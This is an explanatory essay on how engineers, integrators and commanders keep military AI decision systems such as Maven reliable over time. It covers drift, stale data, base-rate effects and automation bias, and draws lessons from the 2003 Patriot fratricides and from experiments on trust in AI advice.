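# How engineers and military commanders keep AI decision systems sound over time

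## What AI decision systems do in a headquarters, and why they go wrong over time

An AI decision system is software that uses automated or learned rules to filter information, predict events or recommend actions in support of a military decision. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence reports, identify vehicles in drone and satellite images, propose targets, schedule supplies and draft orders. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), the US military's AI platform for intelligence, targeting and command, which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried in 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top tier of American operational headquarters, held licences for Maven. A commander's staff prepares a decision, but the commander has the authority to make it and is responsible for it, whatever the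 software recommends.

AI decision systems become less reliable as the conditions they were built for change. A model that recognised enemy vehicles well in spring may do worse in autumn, after the enemy has bought new trucks or learned to hide the old ones. A list of buildings can fall out of date while the software that reads it runs without faults. Neither engineers nor officers can keep such a system sound alone, because engineers seldom see the battlefield and officers seldom understand the model.

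### From sensor to order

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe six functions of an AI decision system. It takes in many kinds of data, generates information for particular users, lets those users build their own displays, automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision, shares its stored knowledge with other headquarters, and exchanges data directly with older military systems. An invented example shows how these functions work together. A corps headquarters, which commands several divisions, is looking for mobile rocket launchers, and one of its drones is filming a stretch of road.

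The system in the film combines radar tracks, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and stored lists of known sites. The people who wrote the software control almost none of these inputs. Staff officers decide where the drone flies, the agencies and units that keep the stored records can correct them, and the engineers who connected the feeds can add one or cut one off. The enemy also affects the data by using camouflage and decoys.

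A model then computes a score for each object in the film, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Developers are the engineers or data scientists, in a company or in uniform, who build, train or change the system. They have most of the power at this step because they choose the training images and decide when to retrain the model. The threshold is a setting, and some products let the headquarters change it. Lowering it catches more launchers but also causes more false alarms from objects such as tractors.

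The alert appears on the screen as a symbol on a map. The operators, who are the members of the forces working with the system day to day, can often rearrange the display and may even reorder the checks so that some run in parallel. These choices affect more than appearance. If the display omits the age of a record or the model's score, nobody later in the process will be prompted to ask about it.

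An analyst then studies the image, compares it with other sources and checks the location against the no-strike list, which records the places the force must not attack. Weapons specialists choose a munition and estimate the damage around the target, a task that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not expect software to perform reliably. Any of these staff can reject the alert or send it back.

The commander approves the recommendation, refuses it or asks for another look. Much of the commander's influence comes earlier, in deciding which areas and kinds of target may be attacked, how much risk to bystanders is acceptable and whether the unit uses the system at all. After approval, Maven sends the target's details and the fire order straight to the Army's artillery control system, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Reports on the result of the strike go back into the database, where a mistaken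 report can distort the next recommendation. A fault can enter at any step, and the person who sees it often has no way to fix it.

### The group in the middle

Public debate mostly overlooks the people who work between the developers and the headquarters. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, call them integrators, meaning the people or firms that fit a system into an organisation and translate between its builders and its users. Project managers, lawyers, security experts and human factors specialists may do this work, and a very experienced person may belong to more than one group. The article calls everyone who receives the system a user. For targeting, it helps to split users into operators and commanders, since an operator may face hundreds of alerts for every one that reaches the commander.

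*Integrators at War* (Müller and colleagues, 2025 draft) places integrators in a "sandwich position" between developers and the headquarters. They have to tell developers how the headquarters really works, and tell the headquarters what an output means and where it stops being reliable. Nobody notices them when they do this well. When something fails, the paper remarks, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the fit between design and use. Its historical example is the Japanese navy's repeated use of one codeword for Midway in 1942, which helped American codebreakers work out where the attack would fall. The paper attributes this to poor integration, because better teaching would have led the users to vary their codewords. This explanation understates the weakness of the code itself, which the Americans had to penetrate before a repeated word could help them, but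 the example does show how users' habits can undo a technical safeguard.

Rank makes the integrator's work harder, since an integrator may be an outside consultant whose users are generals or ministers. Müller and colleagues warn of "employee silence", in which people who see a problem keep it to themselves. A powerful user can overrule the integrator, end the contract or bypass a tool that seems too fussy. An integrator who adds every safeguard that a developer recommends may therefore end up with a system that nobody uses. The article cites a 2003 evaluation of US military planning software, whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a plan and avoided the richer, more complicated method on offer.

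They write about the decision to go to war, which they consider especially hard for AI because past cases are few and nobody can find out what would have happened had a government chosen otherwise. Targeting decisions recur daily, and someone can often establish afterwards whether a vehicle was a launcher. So the account of the groups and their disagreements applies to a corps headquarters better than the pessimism about learning from results does. The account is conceptual, with a hypothetical worked case, and does not count how many failures begin in integration.

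### Why cheaper prediction raises the value of judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues on economic grounds that the people in this chain will still be needed as software gets better at recognising launchers. In Georgia Tech's summary, the paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using data to fill in something unknown, such as whether a shape on a road is a launcher. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter, what risks are acceptable and whether a recommendation fits the situation. When a good becomes cheaper, the goods people need alongside it become more valuable, as cheap cars raised the value of roads. Machine learning has made prediction easier, so data and judgement have become more valuable.

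The economics comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, who define judgement as the process of determining payoffs. In their model a person chooses between a safe action, which pays the same whatever the facts turn out to be, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the facts. Carried over to targeting, holding fire is the safe action and firing the risky one. Let p be the probability that the object is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the harm of hitting something else, and count holding fire as zero. Firing then does better than holding fire only if

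p × B > (1 − p) × C, or, rearranged, p / (1 − p) > C / B.

The model estimates p, but B and C depend on what the operation is for and on what the object might be if it is not a launcher, which no amount of drone film can show. A better estimate of p helps a staff little unless it has thought hard about B and C, so prediction and judgement are complements. The inequality is far too simple to be a rule for opening fire. Holding fire also causes harm when the launcher is real, and the law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians however large B may be.

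Agrawal and his co-authors say that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. War makes that condition harder to meet, and Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that good data and clear judgement may be missing there. In their abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they conclude that forces that adopt AI will tend to become more complex, because someone has to manage the data and settle the questions of judgement. They add that data and judgement will become attractive targets for an opponent.

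The claim about complexity can be true even if Maven brings the large savings in staff that its supporters report, because a targeting cell may shrink while the organisation around it adds people to maintain feeds, test models and argue about thresholds. Later evidence supports Goldfarb and Lindsay on data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined how AI could help with two other staff tasks, supplying artillery with ammunition and planning a day's air missions, and found that access to data was the main obstacle in both. Writing the software looked manageable, but the information it needed was in slides and home-made spreadsheets in individual units.

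### Limits of scope, data and human use

A commander should consider the limits of an AI decision system before relying on it. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups these limits under scope, data and human use.

A system's scope is the range of tasks and settings for which developers built and tested it. Some predictions rest on physics, such as the impact point of a ballistic missile. Weather also obeys physical laws, and instruments measure it densely, yet forecasts stay reliable for only about a week. An enemy's next move is harder to predict because it follows no such laws and can't be measured as densely. The report compares it to an opponent's next throw in rock, paper, scissors, which remains partly uncertain however much data anyone collects. Large language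 models, the programs behind chatbots, pose a different problem because they respond fluently to requests far outside what their developers tested. A tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot a missing indicator or an invented fact.

The data are often scarce as well as skewed. Wars are rare, and enemies hide the equipment a model most needs data on. Friendly units with poor communications report late or inaccurately, while one busy sensor can produce far more data than all the others. Simulation helps with missiles and tanks, whose mechanics engineers can test, but much less with human behaviour.

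People who use these systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In its strong form, people trust the system even when it contradicts their own senses, and Probasco and colleagues cite the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems as documented cases. Explanations do not always help, because language models can fabricate reasons for a recommendation, and research has found that such reasons make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Organisations can be biased too, as leaders who see output arrive faster may conclude that the decision needs fewer people.

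The paper draws on published research, official statements and companies' descriptions of their products, and acknowledges a lack of exact information about how each system works inside. Its framework can therefore help a commander see where to look for trouble, but it doesn't measure how often any particular product fails.

### Four ways a fielded system goes wrong

Some of these limits exist from the start, and good testing can find them. Those that appear later are harder to catch, because people still trust the earlier test results.

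Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the conditions in which a model is used no longer match its training data. In 2020, models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail as the pandemic changed people's habits. A military classifier trained to find tanks in European winter scenes may miss them in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones. Operators will probably be the first to notice gross errors, such as alerts on haystacks. A slow decline, or a rise in targets that the model misses altogether, is more likely to appear first in the developers' figures, if someone sends them checked results from the field. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that tools to detect such failures automatically are still generally lacking, and that a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

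Stale data is stored information that is no longer correct, and it can cause errors even when the model works as designed. For example, staff may move a building from the target list to the no-strike list after receiving new intelligence, while one headquarters keeps using last week's copy. Separate classified networks and poor communications often force staffs to keep several copies, and acting on an outdated one can kill civilians or friendly troops. Accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, point to outdated information. An analyst who knows the place will probably notice the problem first, because the developers' tests will all come back normal. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour a single shared database, which removes the disagreement between copies but also means that one uncorrected record misleads everybody at once.

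A mission can change while the software and data stay the same. The corps might set its detector to miss as few launchers as possible during an invasion, then six months later be supervising a ceasefire, when one mistaken strike could restart the war. C in the inequality above is now far larger, but nobody has changed the threshold. The commander receives the new orders first but may not realise that the threshold in a settings menu was chosen for the old mission. Probasco and colleagues point to an older practice that handles this well. The US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a ship's last-ditch gun against missiles, can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a known procedure.

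Changes in how people use the system are the hardest to notice. Operators open every image in the first month, but after several hundred correct alerts they glance at the score and click to approve. They may also start using the tool for jobs nobody tested it on, or their superiors may remove a reviewer because the queue is always empty. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the belief that the system "already cross-checks everything" as a variant of automation bias. Operators rarely notice this in themselves, and quicker approvals look like progress to a commander. An integrator who returns every few weeks and watches people work is most likely to notice it first. The developers could also notice it if their logs recorded the time between each alert and its approval.

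### A worked example: the same detector, fewer targets

A system's performance can decline sharply without any change to its software. For example, a hypothetical detector finds 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. At first, 20% of the objects it examines are real targets. Then the launchers become scarcer, or the staff sends the drone over a busy town, and the share falls to 2%. The results for every 1,000 objects are as follows:

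| | Targets are 20% of objects | Targets are 2% of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 200 | 20 |
| Other objects | 800 | 980 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 82% | 27% |
| Share of all objects sorted correctly | 94.0% | 94.9% |

The general formula follows from the counts. If d is the share of real targets that the detector finds, f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags and t the share of targets among all objects, then

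share of correct alerts = (d × t) / (d × t + f × (1 − t)).

Only t has changed. Statisticians call this a change in the base rate, and it is a borderline kind of drift, since d and f are as good as they were on delivery. A developer who tracks the share of objects sorted correctly (the bottom row of the table) will report a slight improvement in the same month that most alerts become wrong. The operators' screen will also look calmer, with 67 alerts instead of 220.

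The odds that an alert is correct have dropped from 4.5 (180 to 40) to about 0.37 (18 to 49). By the inequality given earlier, firing on an alert alone used to make sense as long as hitting the wrong object was no more than 4.5 times as bad as destroying a launcher was good. That limit is now about 0.37, so a commander who weighs mistakes as heavily as successes should no longer fire on an alert alone.

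Developers could try to reduce false alerts, but to raise the share of alerts that are correct from 27% back to 82% while still finding 90% of targets, they would have to cut the false alert rate from 5% to about 0.4%. The staff could require confirmation from a second sensor. If that sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 87% of the alerts that both sensors confirm will be correct, but the pair will find only 81% of real targets. An analyst can do the second check instead if their mistakes are also independent of the first sensor's, but an analyst who habitually agrees with the machine leaves the share of correct alerts at 27%.

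The 90% and the 5% are measures of performance, as is speed. They show how well the software does its task. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the military purpose was achieved within its legal and moral limits. If the purpose is to stop rocket fire on a town, the figures to watch are the number of rockets that land there and the harm that the corps's own strikes do to civilians. Performance figures alone don't show whether the purpose was achieved. They are the same whether launchers have become rare because the enemy hid them among farm vehicles or because the corps destroyed most of them. In the first case, the campaign is in trouble. In the second, it has gone well, and the commander should ask whether to keep the detector running at all.

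The share of correct alerts does not belong fully to either kind. Predicting it requires the error rates, which the developers hold, and an estimate of how common targets are, which only the staff can give. A simple log is enough to detect the change afterwards, because the share of alerts that careful analysts reject would climb from 18% to 73%. But the log helps only if analysts record their rejections and someone on the engineering team reads them.

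### Precautions for commanders

Probasco and colleagues recommend five precautions, all concerning people and organisations. Commanders should set the time, place and conditions in which a unit may use a system, and be ready to withdraw it when conditions change. Operators should train and qualify, and those involved in lethal operations should take examinations. The whole unit should be recertified frequently, if not continuously, and should share its logs and performance figures with data scientists, testers and operations analysts. Each unit should also have a "Responsible AI officer", modelled on the safety officers many units already have, to record incidents in a central collection that developers and other units can search.

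The five precautions do not address the four ways of going wrong equally well. Conditions for use deal with a changed mission, provided that the commander reviews them whenever the orders change. Certification with shared logs is the best defence against drift, and the only precaution that regularly informs engineers of operators' experience. Training helps against automation bias at first, but a qualification is little evidence of someone's habits months later. The precautions are weakest against stale data. The report tells commanders to ask how often the data are updated, but no precaution makes anyone responsible for updating the data.

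The main American policy on autonomy does not fill the gap either. Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action for a commander.

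## Patriot air defence in 2003: crews and engineers working apart

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, used programmed rules, not machine learning, to classify targets in 2003. This report includes it because its failures are unusually well documented. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Official inquiries in Britain and the United States examined what the crews had known about the system and what its designers and testers had never told them.

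A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded airspace, where its "brittle" rules handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

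### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, explains that Patriot classified each radar track by its flight profile and other features, including whether the object answered an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. Its IFF didn't reply, most probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

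The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried its IFF and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado. The Board thought if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course.

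*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a much shorter decision time, less than 10 seconds. The Board's figure deserves more weight because the investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

A minute might have been enough to ask someone else, but the battery could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Board suspected that this poor link was part of the reason nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

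Several groups could have prevented the shot, but only together. The Board said the missile criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. That would have required intelligence officers who knew Iraq's weapons and engineers who could change the software. The planners of the route home had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions. The crew's instructors had concentrated on generic threats and taught little about Iraq's own missiles or how to recognise a false alarm.

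### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters, who controlled the batteries' fire, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, a new type that switches on its own seeker near the target, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier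 Kitty Hawk.

The commanders' precaution was reasonable, but it meant that the ordinary order "ready" would fire an interceptor whenever the automatic mode was on and the system was reporting a missile. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An engineer who knew the firing logic could have pointed out the danger when the commanders changed the procedure. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

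### Why Patriot had an automatic mode at all

The same units also did the job the Army had sent them to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were fairly slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range still made them somewhat demanding targets.

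Delay would have been dangerous against such missiles. Hawley criticises the automatic mode, but he accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in every step. In a mass attack, operators who trusted the system too little could be overwhelmed. After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley puts down to luck. He reports that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

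The Defense Science Board found three weaknesses behind the losses. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The different air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be operating almost alone. Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days.

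The third weakness is the base-rate problem from the earlier launcher detector example. US Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, even though this amounted to only about one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

### Faults that testers saw and crews did not hear about

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory what had gone wrong with Patriot in 2003. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. Hawley reported in 2007 that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully correct the fault in later software and kept looking for more advanced technology to fix it. Information about the fault never reached operator training, tactics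 or the units' standing procedures.

The way Patriot was tested helped to hide the problem. Evaluators tended to treat human errors as training problems for the units to fix later, and mostly nobody fixed them. They also assumed that operators would make up for the known weakness in classification, but no test checked whether operators could. Hawley also criticises his own profession, human factors. Its specialists kept assessing screens and controls as if crews still ran Patriot by hand, although the crews' main task had become supervising a machine.

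Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had made the Army less willing to listen to warnings. After the first war against Iraq, the Army claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), it later lowered its figures, and the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, concluded that Patriot had destroyed only 9% of the Scuds it engaged. By then trust in the automatic mode had spread. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on it, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army went on to use less experienced crews and to train them less. Twelve years after Hawley wrote the paper, a warrant officer from the Army's investigation told him that it had "predicted everything".

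Hawley is therefore partly judging his own forecast. Much of this history depends on his account, but the central point does not, because the British Board and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

### Drills in place of judgement

Crews learned to operate Patriot largely by repeating set sequences, and units treated a completed drill as proof that a crew was ready. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. A drill can teach an operator which buttons to press when a missile symbol appears, but it does not teach the operator to ask whether the symbol makes sense, for instance whether Iraq is likely to have such a missile or whether a friendly aircraft is due back on that path. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the control stations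 and at battalion headquarters, where these questions mattered most.

Better training would not fully solve the problem, because people are bad at supervising a system that seldom errs. In his request to the laboratory, Vane described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley explains that automation leaves the operator with less to do but more indicators to watch, and that a long run of correct results makes checking feel unnecessary. So when something unusual happens, the operator is slow to notice it and then has to work out the whole situation before acting. Hawley came to doubt that anyone could supervise a complex automated system reliably. He argues that with a badly trained crew, such a system is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control.

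### What the Army changed, and what lasted

Both countries made changes after the inquiries. The RAF's reviewing commander asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and for a cockpit warning that covered all IFF failures. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

The US Army developed new software to deal with the faults seen in 2003. It also tried a coordination centre at battalion headquarters, which would decide whether to fire instead of the two people in a battery's control station. Hawley's team joined the operational test of both and watched the test unit prepare from late 2005 to the summer of 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the intended standard. In the test, engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The request to release the software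 nevertheless said that all was well and mostly ignored these results.

By 2017 the Army had made some of the changes. Hawley thought the most important was its acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. The Army had added oversight to the decision to fire, and trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question a classification. But the courses were not much longer, and the Army still routinely reassigned operators before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued to appear in software tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

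Hawley also blames the order of steps in Pentagon procurement. Officials fix the requirements first, developers build to them, and most of the serious evaluation happens just before a formal deadline, when little time or money is left to change the design. Operators' experience then comes too late to affect the system they will use.

### An experiment on trusting advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which cites the Patriot losses, reports an experiment on how often people in general defer to a machine, a question the inquiries could not answer. The experiment involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds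 for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and whether its advice was right.

How often participants changed their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The rate was about 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to see its limits.

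The curve measures changed answers, which are not the same as automation bias, since changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. There is also little data at the top of the scale, as only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The participants were members of the public, and although Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently, a later study casts doubt on that.

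Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. The paper gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct information from their Aegis system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

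The study does not establish that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the cadets took the survey three years later, volunteered for it, and scored much better in the practice rounds. Both experiments were also very different from a night in a Patriot control station. The participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and in the easier rounds they could check the advice against a picture. The Patriot battery saw the Tornado only as a symbol that the system had already labelled. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, which is too short for the boredom that worried Vane to set in.

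The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had finished extensive testing, and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a false assurance would presumably have swayed them just as much as a true one. In 2003 the Army told its Patriot crews that they could trust the system, although its own tests had shown otherwise.

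## The 18th Airborne Corps and the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. From 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters in North Carolina that commands four Army divisions and deploys at short notice, worked with company engineers to turn the project's software into a system for directing artillery and air strikes. Unlike Patriot's crews and designers, who had worked apart, the corps's soldiers and the engineers sat side by side and revised the software every few months. There is good evidence that they made targeting much faster, but much less on whether they made it more accurate.

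### From drone video to artillery

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, an intelligence officer, ran Project Maven from its start until late 2021. He had tracked suspects in Afghanistan with spreadsheets and thought American forces had excellent weapons but poor records. By the time he reached the Pentagon in 2016, drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This simple demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Work approved the project and wanted it in real use by the end of the year.

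Officials publicly described Project Maven as a narrow effort to sort drone footage. Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI for targeting too.

The team chose Somalia for an early trial, partly because a failure there would attract little attention and partly because someone on the team knew a commander. The algorithms examined each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and they marked almost everything in view. The analysts soon stopped using them. The project then sent someone who understood drone analysts' work to help on their shifts. According to Manson, interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), this helper persuaded the analysts to try the software again and adjust how they used it. One question was whether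 to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

According to Kraus, the algorithms' detections were still wrong more than half the time. They became useful because analysts could now check them quickly and dismiss the wrong ones, and because the algorithms occasionally caught things that tired people missed. The helper was doing the work of an integrator, although the job wasn't called that.

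The project also had trouble with its suppliers. Google provided algorithms and was supposed to build a map display for the whole project, but its employees protested in 2018 and the company let its contract lapse the next year. Another firm maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and ended the work. Cukor turned to Palantir for the display, having used the data analysis company's software in Afghanistan. Palantir built a pilot version in about six months, in competition with other firms, and the pilot became Maven.

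The Army at first made a military intelligence brigade its main contact for the project, but Cukor wanted AI closer to the units that fire weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how he found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps. This CSET study is the fullest account of what followed. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps was also a formal partner in the research and supplied data for it, so the study is a well-informed account of how the work was done but not an independent evaluation of the results.

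The corps called its exercises Scarlet Dragon. The first, in 2020, was a tabletop exercise in the basement of its headquarters, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. Late that year an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images of the corps's base, and a Marine missile system hit it. Sending the target's details digitally from the algorithm to the missile system took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said in August 2024 that the same step now took less than a minute.

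### What Maven does between finding a target and assessing the strike

Before Maven, the Army staffs who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images. They collected data, sought permission, matched munitions to targets and passed on orders largely by hand, and each handover could introduce an error.

Maven collects the images and other sensor data in one place and lets users choose which algorithms to run on them. It then takes each possible target through the steps described earlier, from the analyst's review to the commander's approval. Two additional steps rank the target against others and assign it to a firing unit. A map shows friendly forces alongside the targets. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and store the results in Maven. Each user sees only what their role and security clearance allow, which let officers from other NATO countries join an exercise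 in 2023.

Much of this work is record-keeping and routing, which probably accounts for most of the time saved. The learned models matter mainly at the start, when they select which images an analyst looks at. Staff can correct a false alert at several later steps, but those steps don't recover targets the models missed.

Maven also reduced how much people do. Manson told Hendrix that, in 2023 and 2024, staff described to her a decision cycle in which a person acted at six points. With Maven, software took over three of them, leaving a person to supervise at one. People still made the final decision to strike.

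The system has grown beyond drone video. By Manson's count, it now takes in more than 150 data feeds and includes the work of more than 50 companies. More feeds give staff more ways to check a target, but somebody has to keep each one accurate.

### One 90-day cycle

The corps and its suppliers worked in cycles of 90 days, which combined development, security checks and use by soldiers.

A cycle began with a goal, such as faster handling of satellite images. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's officer for using AI in artillery and other fires, could set a goal like this without specifying the software. The contracts made this possible because about 70% of the money came through the Army Research Laboratory's broad agency announcement, an open invitation to propose research. With Patriot, officials had fixed detailed requirements first and discovered the problems years later.

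ECS Federal, the defence contractor that served as integrator, listened to what the soldiers wanted, then found companies that could provide it and hired them as subcontractors. It connected them through a network with separate enclosures, so that a firm new to defence could work on the project without first gaining access to everything. The project sometimes gave the same task to more than one company. At various times two firms designed the user interface, two supplied cloud computing and several wrote competing vision algorithms. ECS also dropped some firms. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70.

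Engineers from the companies then worked beside the soldiers, teaching them to use the software and noting which features helped and which annoyed them. Palantir's engineers worked at the corps's base and went on several of its deployments abroad. They said that being close to the operators let them improve the software faster and made them care more about the unit's mission. Probasco thinks this contact probably explains why the display was easy to use and why the software followed steps the corps's staff already knew.

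The MORSE Corporation ran testing throughout. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists MORSE's contract separately from the three held by ECS, the integrator. MORSE therefore did not depend on ECS for its contract, which should have made it easier to report problems. Project Maven's office also reviewed the test results for each version and met the contractors every week.

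Soldiers then used the new version in an exercise to practise the whole process from finding a target to firing at it. They began with simple simulations and worked up to real units firing live rounds at practice targets. In the early 2023 exercise, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, a B-52 bomber dropped live ordnance on a target that Maven had passed to it through an air operations centre. Major Adam Schinder, who observed the series for another Army command, said that frequent exercises let the corps tackle small problems under less pressure. Features that failed during an exercise went back to their developers, and O'Callaghan could change the goal, the supplier or the corps's own procedures before the next cycle.

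The actual timetable was less regular than this suggests. The inspector general confirms the 90-day periods but also reports that the developers produced an improved algorithm about every six months. The corps held at least ten rounds of Scarlet Dragon between late 2020 and August 2024, or fewer than three a year. So 90 days was probably enough to change a display or a procedure, while a better model took two cycles. Some cycles must also have ended in an event smaller than a full exercise.

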